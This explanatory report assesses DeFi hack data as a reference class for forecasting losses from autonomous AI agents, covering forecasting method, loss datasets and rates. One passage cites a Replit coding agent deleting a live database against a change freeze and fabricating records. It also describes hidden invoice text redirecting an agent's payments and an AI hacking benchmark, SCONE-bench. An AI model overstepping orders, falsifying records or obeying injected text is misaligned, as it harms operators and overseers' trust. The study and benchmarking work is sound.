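# Decentralized finance hacks as a guide to future losses from autonomous AI agents

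## What is being forecast, and what does a reference class do?

Autonomous agents are AI systems that plan and act through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure such systems, describes agents "placing orders, moving funds, modifying software". Companies are already building payment systems for them. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched wallets specifically for agents (Ross, *Agent Payments*, 2026).

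AI agents' payments are small so far. x402, an open standard for payments between programs, has handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions since May 2025, or roughly 14 cents a payment, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) finds that most x402 volume does not come from agents. But payment volume is a poor guide to potential losses, since an agent with the right permissions can also delete a database or change a live system.

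Forecasters have little data on losses from AI agents. Few of these losses have a published dollar amount, and Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs. They suggest using the costs of incidents of the same kind that involved no AI.

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is one possible reference class for losses from autonomous AI agents. It consists of lending, trading and other financial services run by programs on public blockchains. Like agents, these programs move money without a person approving each transfer. Their failures are also unusually visible. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) counts 1,075 loss events since 2020. No published work appears to develop the comparison with agents in full, so applying the sourced DeFi figures to agents is mostly inference.

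### Forecasting from a class of past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to forecast a new one. The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Singular information describes the case at hand, while distributional information describes how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of a novel's sales, the first would include its author, style and plot, and the second would include the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

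Planners who forecast from the details of their own project tend to underestimate how long it will take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take, instead of listing the ways this one might fail.

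They did not want forecasters to throw away what they know about the particular case. Their procedure has five steps: choose a class, estimate the spread of its outcomes, make an intuitive estimate for the new case, judge how predictable such cases are, and then pull the estimate toward the class average. The last step has a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

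Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. If the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 8,800. We have hardly any past predictions of agent losses to estimate ρ from, which is a reason to use a low value and so keep the forecast close to the class average.

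The best-known illustration comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the team guessed it needed another 18 to 30 months. He asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team finished about eight years later. Kahneman acknowledged in the McKinsey Quarterly that this is weak evidence, because the close match was surely a fluke and a well-chosen class can only be expected to show "where the ballpark is".

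Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, reduced the idea to three steps in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006): find a class of similar past projects, establish the probability distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. A fuller version of the paper, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), shows how this worked for British transport. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed road projects to calculate how much a planner should add to a budget. A planner willing to accept a 50% chance of overrunning would add 15%, while the addition was 32% for a 20% chance and 45% for a 10% chance. The reference class supplies the distribution, but planners still have to decide how much risk to accept.

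Flyvbjerg concedes that past cases may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any of them, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to agents. Trout and colleagues add that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so models built on past losses will lag behind. This is a serious objection, but it applies to any loss history, including one made up entirely of agent incidents, and DeFi at least has many recorded losses.

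### One case, many classes

Flyvbjerg's first step, choosing the reference class, is the hardest to defend. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and different choices give different forecasts. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the budget for a new tram line in Edinburgh, which had a base cost of £255 million. Arup treated the tram as a rail project, added 57% to reduce the chance of an overrun to 20%, and arrived at £400 million. Treating it as a road project would have given about £337 million.

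An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class a forecaster puts it in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it affects not only accounts that define probability as a frequency, which is the usual view, but also versions of the main rival accounts, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling the forecast a personal judgement.

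An agent that buys supplies for a company and pays for some of them from a crypto wallet could be put in a reference class with DeFi programs, ordinary payment software, employees who hold a company card, or customer-service chatbots. Each class has its own rate of loss, and nothing about the agent determines which rate is right.

When past cases look too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the quantity to be predicted. Development projects in different technologies have very different costs, for example, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets may be comparable. Similarly, the typical dollar loss from a DeFi hack is little help in predicting how much a purchasing agent will lose, but the share of available money taken in each incident might be useful.

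Calling a comparison a "reference class" can make it seem better supported than it is. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo says a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does. DeFi hacks provide a large enough sample, but it is unclear whether they resemble losses from AI agents closely enough, and the answer may differ between parts of the forecast.

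### How a DeFi protocol holds and loses money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. A protocol is a DeFi service made of one or more smart contracts. The following example describes a lending protocol, using invented figures.

Depositors put in $100 million of tokens, each meant to be worth a dollar, to earn interest. Borrowers take out $60 million of them. Nobody checks a borrower's identity or income, so each borrower must first lock up other tokens worth more than the loan as collateral, which totals $90 million here. The contracts now hold $40 million of unborrowed deposits and $90 million of collateral. The sum, $130 million, is the protocol's total value locked (TVL).

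A price feed, known as an oracle, supplies the contracts with the market value of the collateral. If that value falls too close to the size of a loan, anyone can repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. This process, called liquidation, protects depositors as long as the price is right.

In February 2026, the price feed at a lending protocol called Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Healthy loans appeared to have almost no collateral, automated programs began liquidating them, and within minutes Moonwell had $1.78 million of bad debt. Bundi classes the cause as a configuration mistake by the team, since no one had broken the code and the contracts ran as written.

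An audit, in which a security firm examines a protocol's code for flaws, might well miss this kind of mistake. Bundi observes that standard audits don't protect against insider fraud or configuration errors, which together account for 26% of the money lost in lending. Nearly all of that share is insider fraud, however, so configuration errors like Moonwell's have caused small losses by DeFi standards.

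Bridges are protocols that move assets between blockchains. A user typically locks tokens in a contract on one chain, and the bridge issues matching tokens on another. The locked tokens accumulate in a single pool, which can grow very large.

Bundi uses TVL to measure exposure, the most a system could lose at a given moment, because a successful attack can drain everything a contract holds, including money that backs no active loan. No single protocol has had enough losses for its own statistics, so Bundi also uses TVL to pool all the protocols in a sector, assuming that they share one loss process per dollar held. Bundi admits that a larger or more complex protocol may carry more risk per dollar.

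A service's forecast depends heavily on which sector it is assigned to. Bundi's fitted rates are 32.9 loss events a year for lending, which holds $66.8 billion, and 35.3 a year for yield products, which place deposits in other protocols to earn a return and hold $11.4 billion. That is about 0.5 events a year per billion dollars in lending and about 3.1 in yield products. These rates are rough, because the events span six years and the TVL figures cover only the latest one. A service that collects deposits and lends them out through other protocols could reasonably go in either sector, and its forecast would be about six times higher as a yield product. The reference class problem therefore arises within DeFi, even before the forecasts are extended to AI agents.

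### Four ways agents lead to losses

Agent losses are also too varied for one rate. Four loss channels differ in who or what sets off the loss:

- Agent error: the agent makes a mistake and there is no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it.
- Agent manipulation: someone tricks the agent. An invoice might contain hidden text that instructs a purchasing agent to pay a different account.
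- Agent-run attack: an attacker uses an agent against somebody else's system. One agent took two hours to gain read and write access to the database behind an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey.
- Unsanctioned agent action: the agent acts outside its instructions. A coding agent from the software company Replit, under orders to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and fabricated about 4,000 records.

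The three real cases come from Trout and colleagues, who sort failures somewhat differently. They classify failures by the agent's defects, so they have no separate category for an agent that works exactly as its criminal user intends. A loss forecast needs this category because the victim of such an attack may not use agents at all.

Errors and unsanctioned actions can be hard to tell apart. A workable test is whether the agent crossed a limit that its operator had set. By that test, the chatbot's wrong answer was an error, since answering customers was its job, while the coding agent's changes were unsanctioned because it had been told to change nothing.

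DeFi is itself a target for agent-run attacks. An agent that finds a flaw in a lending protocol can take the money, and the theft then becomes part of the DeFi record. A forecaster of these attacks can extend that record directly, allowing for attackers' improving tools. For the other three channels, DeFi is only an analogy. Moonwell's bad price resembles an agent error, and feeding a protocol false prices resembles tricking an agent. Unsanctioned action has the weakest counterpart, since a smart contract cannot depart from its code. The closest match is probably a protocol's own insiders stealing its funds.

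### Splitting the forecast into factors

Trout and colleagues build an insurance premium around severity × probability × exposure. A small change to that formula makes it easier to see what DeFi can and cannot supply:

annual net loss = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of exposure lost per event × (1 − share recovered)

Exposure is the total across all the systems being considered. A unit of exposure is one system, such as a protocol or an agent, running for a year. The third factor is the share of that system's exposure lost in an event. If a forecaster instead counts events per billion dollars, as in the comparison of lending and yield products, the third factor must be the amount of money lost per event for the units to be consistent.

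Suppose a company runs 200 purchasing agents, each able to spend up to $500,000, for a total exposure of $100 million. Suppose also that one agent in fifty has a loss event each year, that the event takes 30% of what the agent controlled, and that the company gets a quarter of it back:

$100 million × 0.02 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.25) = $450,000 a year

That is four events of $150,000 each, or a gross loss of $600,000, of which $450,000 stays lost.

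Each factor may or may not transfer from DeFi to agents, independently of the others. Exposure is the clearest mismatch, because anyone can read a protocol's holdings off a blockchain, but no public ledger shows what an agent with access to the customer database could destroy. Frequency could be higher or lower for agents. Strangers can study a public protocol's code and balances, while a company's agent may be hidden from view but still read email from anyone. The share lost depends on limits. A flaw in a smart contract can empty it, whereas a spending cap that held each loss to 3% of the agent's budget would cut the company's figure to $45,000. Recovery depends on how the money moved. If banks could reverse three quarters of the payments, the original $450,000 would fall to $150,000.

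The formula multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors do not move together, and larger pools of money may well attract more attacks. Bundi also treats the number and size of losses as independent, following banking practice. An average can also be a poor summary, or not exist at all, when the tail index, which measures how heavy the tail of a loss distribution is, reaches 1. Stating each loss as a share of exposure ensures that the average exists, since no event can take more than 100%.

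The expected annual loss doesn't show how losses are spread across years. Suppose the 200 agents all run on one AI model, and once in fifty years a single fault affects all of them. The company loses $30 million gross, or $22.5 million net, in that year and nothing in the other forty-nine. The expected annual loss is still $450,000, but a company that budgeted that amount would be about $22 million short in the year of the fault.

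## What does the record of DeFi losses contain?

DeFi's losses are unusually visible because every transaction on a public blockchain stays open to inspection. Anyone can see when money left a protocol, which account received it and where it went next, whereas a bank can often keep a fraud private.

Several organizations compile these traces into records of attacks. The DeFi data company DefiLlama runs a list called *Crypto Hacks*. A typical entry describes an attack on the lending service Hydration on December 3, 2026. The attacker took over a price feed, reported that a token was worth $2 billion, and borrowed $2.23 million against a hundredth of one token. The security firm SlowMist publishes a similar list with the amount and method of each attack, and rekt.news publishes articles on individual hacks. De.Fi's *REKT Database*, which the company's security staff build by hand, also covers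 scams. Much of the detail comes from post-mortems, the accounts that protocols and security firms publish after an attack.

These lists need a lot of cleaning. *Mapping the DeFi Crime Landscape* (Carpentier-Desjardins, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, 2023) collected 3,712 records from three trackers and kept only 1,141. Half of the records were warnings about suspicious projects that had not yet taken anyone's money, and another 480 were duplicates. No tracker had published a thorough account of its methods. The amounts looked more reliable, as the team checked 50 of them against other sources, mainly news reports, and 47 matched. However, reporters and trackers may have copied the same first estimate, which would make the matches weaker evidence of accuracy.

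### From 8,662 records to 1,075 events

Bundi's dataset, published in September 2026, combines seven sources that together hold 8,662 records. The sources are the four lists above, an incident library from the security firm BlockSec, and two catalogues that volunteers maintain.

Bundi first removes duplicates in two passes. One groups records with similar names and dates up to 21 days apart. The other matches records within a week of each other whose amounts differ by no more than 10%, whatever their names. The second pass matters for the largest loss in the data, the theft of $624 million in March 2022 from a bridge that served players of the game Axie Infinity. Some sources call the bridge "Ronin Bridge" and others "Ronin Network". Counting the theft twice would add almost 7% to the total.

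When sources disagree about an amount, Bundi takes the median. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, totaling $940 million. It instead keeps the larger estimate when merging two records. If three sources reported $10 million, $12 million and $30 million for the same theft, Bundi would record $12 million and the ack3 dataset would record $30 million.

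Next, Bundi removes cases outside DeFi, such as hacks of centralized exchanges, Ponzi schemes and phishing of individuals. A text search finds most of them, and a hand-made list covers the rest. Bundi reports 153 excluded events, which seems too few to explain why De.Fi's contribution falls from 4,030 records to 704. The figure may cover only the hand-made list, and many of the missing records may be only warnings.

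The last filter removes 89 of the remaining 1,164 events, worth $0.84 billion, because depositors did not bear the loss, as when a thief emptied the protocol's own treasury. The final 1,075 events run from February 2020 to May 2026 and total $9.45 billion in gross losses, including money that thieves later returned. More than one source confirms 536 of these events, about half.

The last filter suits Bundi's purpose of working out what depositors should earn for the risk they take, but it suits a forecast of agent losses less well. When a purchasing agent pays a fraudster, the company that runs it loses its own money, much as a protocol does when it loses its treasury. A forecaster might therefore restore the 89 excluded events, which would bring the total to about $10.3 billion.

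### Losses by sector and cause

Bundi sorts the events into categories from banking regulation, which are given plainer names in the table below. External attacks include code bugs, stolen keys and hijacked websites. Insider fraud is mostly "rug pulls", in which a project's founders steal the deposits. Economic manipulation exploits a protocol's rules without breaking its code, for instance by raising the price of a token and then borrowing against it. Team errors are configuration mistakes like Moonwell's, and chain failures are problems with the underlying blockchain.

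| Sector | Events | External attack | Insider fraud | Economic manipulation | Team error | Chain failure | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 61 | 3,084 | 127 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 3,237 |
| Lending | 207 | 704 | 568 | 928 | 14 | 8 | 2,222 |
| Decentralized exchanges | 341 | 1,044 | 136 | 221 | 0 | 1 | 1,402 |
| Yield products | 222 | 430 | 267 | 206 | 17 | 6 | 926 |
| Derivatives | 71 | 148 | 0 | 275 | 2 | 380 | 805 |
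| Stablecoins | 52 | 178 | 105 | 456 | 27 | 8 | 773 |
| Other | 121 | 35 | 4 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| All | 1,075 | 5,623 | 1,207 | 2,140 | 68 | 415 | 9,452 |

Bridges account for 6% of the events and 34% of the money lost, nearly all of it to external attacks. Lending losses have more varied causes, with economic manipulation accounting for a larger share than either external attacks or insider fraud.

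Team errors are the closest match to an agent's own mistakes, but they make up less than 1% of the money recorded as lost, so DeFi offers little evidence about what such mistakes could cost. The people who compile these records also look mainly for hacks, and may overlook errors from which nobody profited.

The column for external attacks combines losses from flaws in smart contracts with losses from stolen keys and passwords. This makes it less informative than it looks, because many agents don't use smart contracts, while stolen keys and passwords can affect almost any system. Separating the two kinds of loss requires another dataset.

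### Why some totals are ten times larger

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) makes that separation using only rekt.news. Beyer keeps 218 of 242 entries, worth $7.76 billion, from January 2022 to March 2026, and excludes rug pulls and amounts that reflect a protocol's total holdings or a token's market value instead of an actual theft.

Beyer's total includes centralized exchanges, the companies that hold customers' crypto and trade it for them. They account for 24 incidents and $2.28 billion in losses, including $1.44 billion from Bybit in February 2025. Wallet and custody companies add $400 million. Without these two groups, Beyer's total would be about $5.1 billion. The similarity between Beyer's and Bundi's totals is misleading because they cover different years and different victims.

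Other published totals are far higher. BlockEden.xyz's *The $77B DeFi Hack Tracker* gives DeFi's losses as $77.1 billion, citing De.Fi's database. But De.Fi also counts exchange hacks, phishing and exit scams. The largest event it names is the collapse of Terra in May 2022, at over $40 billion, though it concedes this was "not strictly a scam". Terra's stablecoin, a token designed to stay at one dollar, lost its value along with a second token that supported it. Holders lost money because prices fell, without anyone taking their tokens.

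The clearest breakdown comes from Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a study of emergency powers to stop attacks. They divide 705 cases into three groups:

- 10 systemic collapses, such as Terra and the exchange FTX: $61.80 billion
- 94 other cases that an emergency stop could not have helped, such as rug pulls and phishing: $7.41 billion
- 601 technical exploits: $9.60 billion

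The sum is $78.81 billion. Ten cases account for 78% of it, and excluding those and the next 94 brings it close to Bundi's figure. The large total should also be treated with some caution because the project's companion website, the Legitimate Intervention Framework's *The Threat Landscape*, gives $30.15 billion for all losses in 2022 but $40 billion for Terra alone that year.

The running total on Web3 Is Going Great, a website that lists crypto disasters, had reached $80.7 billion by February 2026. Terra and five failed companies make up $60.1 billion of that. The total combines different kinds of figures. For the bankrupt lenders Genesis and BlockFi, the site gives what each company owed, which can be much more than creditors finally lose. It also lists $44 billion that the exchange Bithumb gave away by mistake, all but $132 million of which it got back. The total must exclude most of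 that $44 billion, because Bithumb and Terra alone would come to $84 billion.

| Source | Period | What counts | Cases | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer | 2022 to March 2026 | Hacks, including exchanges, without rug pulls | 218 | 7.76 |
| DefiLlama, DeFi only | To December 2026 | DeFi hacks | Not given | 9.36 |
| Bundi | 2020 to May 2026 | Losses to DeFi depositors, including insider fraud | 1,075 | 9.45 |
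| Elem and Talmon, exploits only | 2016 to 2026 | Technical exploits open to intervention | 601 | 9.60 |
| DefiLlama, all crypto | To December 2026 | Hacks, including exchanges | 1,391 | 27.68 |
| Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues | 2017 to 2022 | Crimes for profit, including exchanges | 1,141 | About 30 |
| Elem and Talmon, all cases | 2016 to 2026 | Exploits, scams and collapses | 705 | 78.81 |
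| Web3 Is Going Great | 2021 to February 2026 | Hacks, scams, fraud and other disasters | Not given | 80.67 |

The totals cluster between $9 billion and $10 billion partly by coincidence. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues counted about $9.3 billion in DeFi losses through the end of 2022, more than three years before Bundi's data end. Their count includes crimes involving individual tokens and whole blockchains, many of which Bundi leaves out. Several of the datasets also draw on the same trackers, so they are not independent checks on one another.

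A single event can greatly change a loss total that includes exchanges. In late October 2026, DefiLlama put losses from all crypto hacks at $21.2 billion. By early December that total had risen to $27.7 billion, mostly because of the theft from Binance, while the DeFi total had risen by less than 1%.

FTX does not belong in a forecast of agent losses, because it failed when its managers misused customer money. It is less clear whether Terra belongs, because its programs ran as written but the design failed, which could also happen to a group of agents that trade with one another. The largest event in Bundi's dataset is Ronin, so the dataset evidently excludes Terra and contains no failure as large as Terra's.

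### Missing cases and doubtful prices

Small thefts often go unrecorded. *Following Devils' Footprint* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recognizes contracts built for price manipulation. The program found 616 of them on real blockchains, only 19 of which had appeared in public reports. Combined losses were $9.25 million, an average of about $15,000 per contract.

Some attackers may have used several contracts, but if each of the other 597 contracts was a separate event, adding them would raise Bundi's count by more than half and the money lost by about 0.1%. The record is therefore much better evidence about total losses than about the number of attacks, and the typical recorded loss is higher than the true one.

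Bundi acknowledges that the record also omits privately settled cases, but expects it to include the large losses. That assumption is reasonable for thefts from public contracts but would be a poor one for agents, since a company whose agent wired money to the wrong account might never tell anyone.

The unreported attack contracts show that blockchain loss data are incomplete, although *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) tells actuaries that they are "complete, automatically captured, reported instantaneously and verifiable". The paper's dataset also seems to contain a serious error. The paper cuts De.Fi's list of more than 3,700 incidents to 631 that an insurer might cover, and reports a mean loss of $86 million with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $1,598 million. A single $40 billion loss among 631 would by itself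 produce a standard deviation of about $1,590 million, so the filter probably failed to remove the Terra collapse. If so, the mean without Terra would be about $23 million, and an insurer that based its prices on the published mean would charge almost four times what it should.

Pricing also makes the loss figures less reliable, because a large sale of a thinly traded token can destroy its value. In November 2026 an attacker took tokens from about 300 accounts on the blockchain LUKSO. DefiLlama lists the loss as $496,000, but the thief sold the tokens for only about $95,000. In the same month another thief took 5.2 million tokens from a project called Wagyu and sold 7% of them for $13.5 million, which crashed the price. DefiLlama lists the $13.5 million in proceeds as the loss, though all the stolen tokens would have been worth $190 million at the average sale price. Both methods are defensible,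 but a total that mixes them is hard to interpret.

### Ronin and the human-caused share

People who compile records of DeFi losses agree more readily on the amount lost than on the cause. In November 2026 someone used a privileged account at a project called POTS Money to take $5.7 million. DefiLlama lists the case under stolen keys but notes that an insider may have been responsible. Under Bundi's scheme, the case would be an external attack if an outsider took the money and insider fraud if an insider did.

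The record probably understates human causes. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues note that an attack on code leaves traces on the blockchain, but deceiving an employee does not. Trackers also publish quickly, while a proper investigation can take months.

Beyer estimates that "human-vector" attacks caused $3.85 billion in losses, or 49.6% of the total. The label covers stolen private keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and attacks on a protocol's voting system. In each case, the cause lies outside the protocol's code, so the category is somewhat broader than its name suggests.

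The Ronin theft should be counted as a human-vector loss. Nine validators approved withdrawals from the bridge, and the attacker obtained the keys of five. Beyer describes the theft this way and uses it to illustrate human-vector attacks, but elsewhere lists Ronin among the 2022 bridge hacks caused by flaws in contracts or signatures. The totals follow the second description, since human-vector losses for 2022 come to $502 million, less than the $624 million lost in Ronin alone. Ronin is probably counted under "access control", because the only other category large enough to hold it is price manipulation, which does not fit the theft.

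Moving Ronin to the human-caused category raises that category's share from 49.6% to about 58%. It also weakens Beyer's finding that such attacks became dominant only from 2023, since their share of 2022 losses rises from 17% to 39%. Bundi's totals would not change, because Bundi puts stolen keys and code bugs in the same column.

Other estimates vary with the definition. DefiLlama (2026) attributes 44% of all value stolen since 2016 to compromised private keys alone. Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues blame human weaknesses for only $980 million of the $7.7 billion taken from DeFi projects up to 2022, or 13%, but they class break-ins to servers and company email as technical.

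Beyer's human-caused share also depends heavily on exchanges, which mostly lose money through stolen keys and phishing. If every exchange and custody loss in Beyer's data had a human cause, the human-caused share among the remaining incidents would be 23% as Beyer classifies them, or 35% with Ronin counted as human-caused. These are minimums, because any exchange loss with a technical cause would leave more of the human-caused total in DeFi. For DeFi alone, "at least a third" is easier to defend than "half".

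## How often are DeFi protocols hacked, and is AI changing the rate?

Bundi's 1,075 loss events come to about 170 a year across DeFi, or 14 a month, but the rate varies by sector. Decentralized exchanges, where people trade tokens through smart contracts, had 54.2 events a year, and stablecoins had 8.3. These figures include rug pulls as well as hacks.

| Sector | Events a year | TVL ($ billion) | Events a year per $ billion |
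|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized exchanges | 54.2 | 14.5 | 3.7 |
| Yield products | 35.3 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Lending | 32.9 | 66.8 | 0.5 |
| Other | 19.2 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| Derivatives | 11.2 | 65.9 | 0.2 |
| Bridges | 9.7 | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| Stablecoins | 8.3 | 26.5 | 0.3 |

The derivatives rate is 71 events divided by 76 months. For stablecoins, the TVL column gives the value of tokens in circulation. The last column is only a rough guide.

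### Why a Poisson model fails

The Poisson model, the usual starting point for counting events, assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. If so, the variance of the monthly count, a measure of how much it varies from month to month, equals its mean. Exchanges averaged 4.49 events a month, so the variance would also be 4.49 under this model.

Bundi found much more variation than that and used a negative binomial model instead. It adds a dispersion parameter, α, which is 0.31 for exchanges:

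variance = mean + α × mean² = 4.49 + 0.31 × 4.49² ≈ 10.7

The negative binomial model can be read as giving each month its own underlying rate, which typically differs from the average by about 56%, the square root of 0.31. This variation has the largest effect on how often extreme months are expected. A month with ten or more exchange events should come about once a year under the negative binomial, compared with about once in five years under a Poisson model. Months with no events should be about five times as common as under the Poisson model.

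Statistical tests reject the Poisson model in five of the seven sectors. The exceptions are derivatives, which narrowly miss the usual significance threshold, and stablecoins, which have the fewest events and so the least evidence either way.

Clustering has several possible causes. One hack can lead to another, as when attackers reuse a method on protocols with copied code. Conditions can also change for all protocols at once. For example, when token prices rise, contracts hold more money and attacks become more rewarding. The rate may also have drifted over the six years, as Bundi acknowledges that loss events have become less frequent since an early wave of rug pulls. Monthly counts alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

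The cause matters for an annual forecast. Bundi treats each month as independent of the one before, so busy and quiet months largely cancel out over a year. The yearly count for exchanges then has a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of about 11. If busy months instead cluster in certain years, the same dispersion applies to the whole year, and the standard deviation is about 31. A year with 85 events would then be unremarkable, whereas it would be very unusual if months were independent.

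### Hacks per protocol and per dollar

The number of loss events can rise merely because there are more protocols to attack. The number per protocol per year is more useful for forecasting, and forecasters could compare it with loss events per agent per year. Calculating it requires a count of protocols, which depends on whether abandoned contracts that still hold money are included. Bundi's 170 events a year would be a rate of 8.5% if there were 2,000 protocols and 1.7% if there were 10,000.

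Bundi's assumption of one loss process per dollar held avoids the problem, but it implies that a protocol's loss events are proportional to its size. Aave V3, a lending service with $11.85 billion, holds about 18% of lending TVL, so it would have about 18% of the sector's loss events, or nearly six a year. That seems far too high for a long-established service. The number of loss events probably tracks the number of protocols more closely than the dollars they hold.

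If agents are like DeFi protocols, a company that splits one budget among 200 agents instead of 20 should expect more loss events, with less money at stake in each. A rate per dollar would give the same expected number of events in both cases.

Losses per dollar are still useful for comparing blockchains of very different sizes. *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, a study of 460 incidents from DefiLlama by the security company Immunefi, finds that protocols lost about 0.42% of their TVL on Ethereum in 2025, 0.42% on Solana and 0.33% on BNB Chain.

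A single hack can dominate the ratio of losses to TVL on a smaller blockchain. In 2025 attackers took $128 million from Balancer, an exchange protocol that ran the same flawed code on several blockchains. Immunefi counts the full loss against each of them, reasoning that users on all of them were exposed. On OP Mainnet, one of the smaller chains, other losses were only 0.49% of TVL. Adding the full Balancer loss raises that to about 37%, although most of the money was presumably taken from other chains.

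### Losses fell after 2022, and incidents jumped in 2026

DeFi lost $2.62 billion to hacks in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025, according to Immunefi, whose count excludes rug pulls and centralized exchanges. The median loss fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. Immunefi concludes that DeFi is getting safer.

Most of the fall in dollar losses came from bridges, which accounted for 73% of losses in 2022 and 3% in 2025. Without bridges, losses fell only from about $710 million to about $660 million. Total value locked grew over the same period, so non-bridge losses per dollar held also fell, but the 80% drop mainly reflects the end of a run of very large bridge thefts.

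TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks across all of crypto in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. That was the most the blockchain analytics company had ever recorded in six months, and 123 of the hacks came in the second quarter. But the amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million.

Other security firms also published figures for the half-year. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes phishing. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports Blockaid's count. The ack3 dataset, which covers only DeFi, records fewer incidents but nearly as much money lost.

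| Source | What counts | Incidents, first half of 2026 | First half of 2025 | Total for 2026 half ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | Hacks across crypto | 207 | 83 | 972 |
| Blockaid, in The Defiant | Verified exploits | 212 | Not given | About 1,100 |
| CertiK | Hacks, scams and phishing | 344 | 345 | 1,316 |
| CertiK, without phishing | Hacks and scams | 281 | 213 | 949 |
| ack3 dataset | DeFi incidents | 135 | Not given | 940 |

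The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) gives the same figures as TRM, 207 incidents and $972 million in losses, but attributes them to Immunefi. Two independent counts are unlikely to match exactly, so the figures are probably TRM's.

CertiK's incident count was flat only because phishing cases fell from 132 to 63. Other incidents rose by 32%, far less than the 149% rise in TRM's count. Blockaid's count seems to have grown faster than either, with about 3.4 times as many verified incidents in six months as in all of 2025, according to Unchained (2026). But that implies Blockaid verified only about 62 incidents in all of 2025, fewer than TRM found in half that year, so some of the increase probably reflects better coverage.

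The increase continued after June. The security firm PeckShield recorded 15 to 20 hacks a month in the first quarter, about 40 a month in the second, and 50 in August, according to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports 64 hacks in November. Those hacks cost $268.8 million, but a French bank lost about $133 million of that and a Brazilian exchange lost $49 million. The other 62 hacks averaged $1.4 million.

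Ordinary clustering is unlikely to explain a jump from 83 hacks to 207. If TRM's counts were as dispersed as Bundi's, which have a variance 3.27 times their mean across sectors, the standard deviation for a half-year that averages 83 hacks would be about 16. The 2026 count of 207 is more than seven standard deviations above that average. Either the underlying rate rose, TRM got better at finding hacks, or both.

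### Did the typical hack get smaller?

A few thefts dominate average losses, so the trend differs between datasets. Excluding the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, TRM's average fell from about $10 million a hack in the first half of 2025 to $4.7 million a year later, while CertiK's rose from about $3.0 million to $3.8 million. With Bybit included, TRM's average for the first half of 2025 was about $28 million.

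The 2026 averages also depend on two thefts in April, of $292 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift Protocol. TRM Labs attributes both to North Korea. Together they make up 59% of the losses TRM counted for the half-year, and the other 205 hacks averaged $1.9 million.

Medians are less sensitive to such cases. TRM's median for early 2026 is $219,000 and CertiK's is $138,703. The median is higher in Bundi's whole dataset, at $500,000, and in Immunefi's figures for 2025, at $1.5 million. These figures suggest that the typical recorded hack has become smaller, although the four sources cover different kinds of incident.

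Better detection would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that price-manipulation contracts that never appeared in public reports took an average of about $15,000 each. If trackers now catch more thefts of that size, their counts will rise and their median loss will fall even if attackers have not changed their behavior. Better detection probably explains part of the increase in 2026, but the trackers do not publish enough detail to say how much.

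### Testing AI agents on past hacks

Researchers can test whether AI agents can hack smart contracts by copying a blockchain as it stood just before a real theft. An agent then attacks the copy, where it can steal only simulated money.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method in 2025 to build SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The work was a project of the Anthropic Fellows program and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. An agent gets an hour to find the flaw and write a working attack, and up to eight attempts at each contract. Ten models between them exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%, and took a simulated $550 million.

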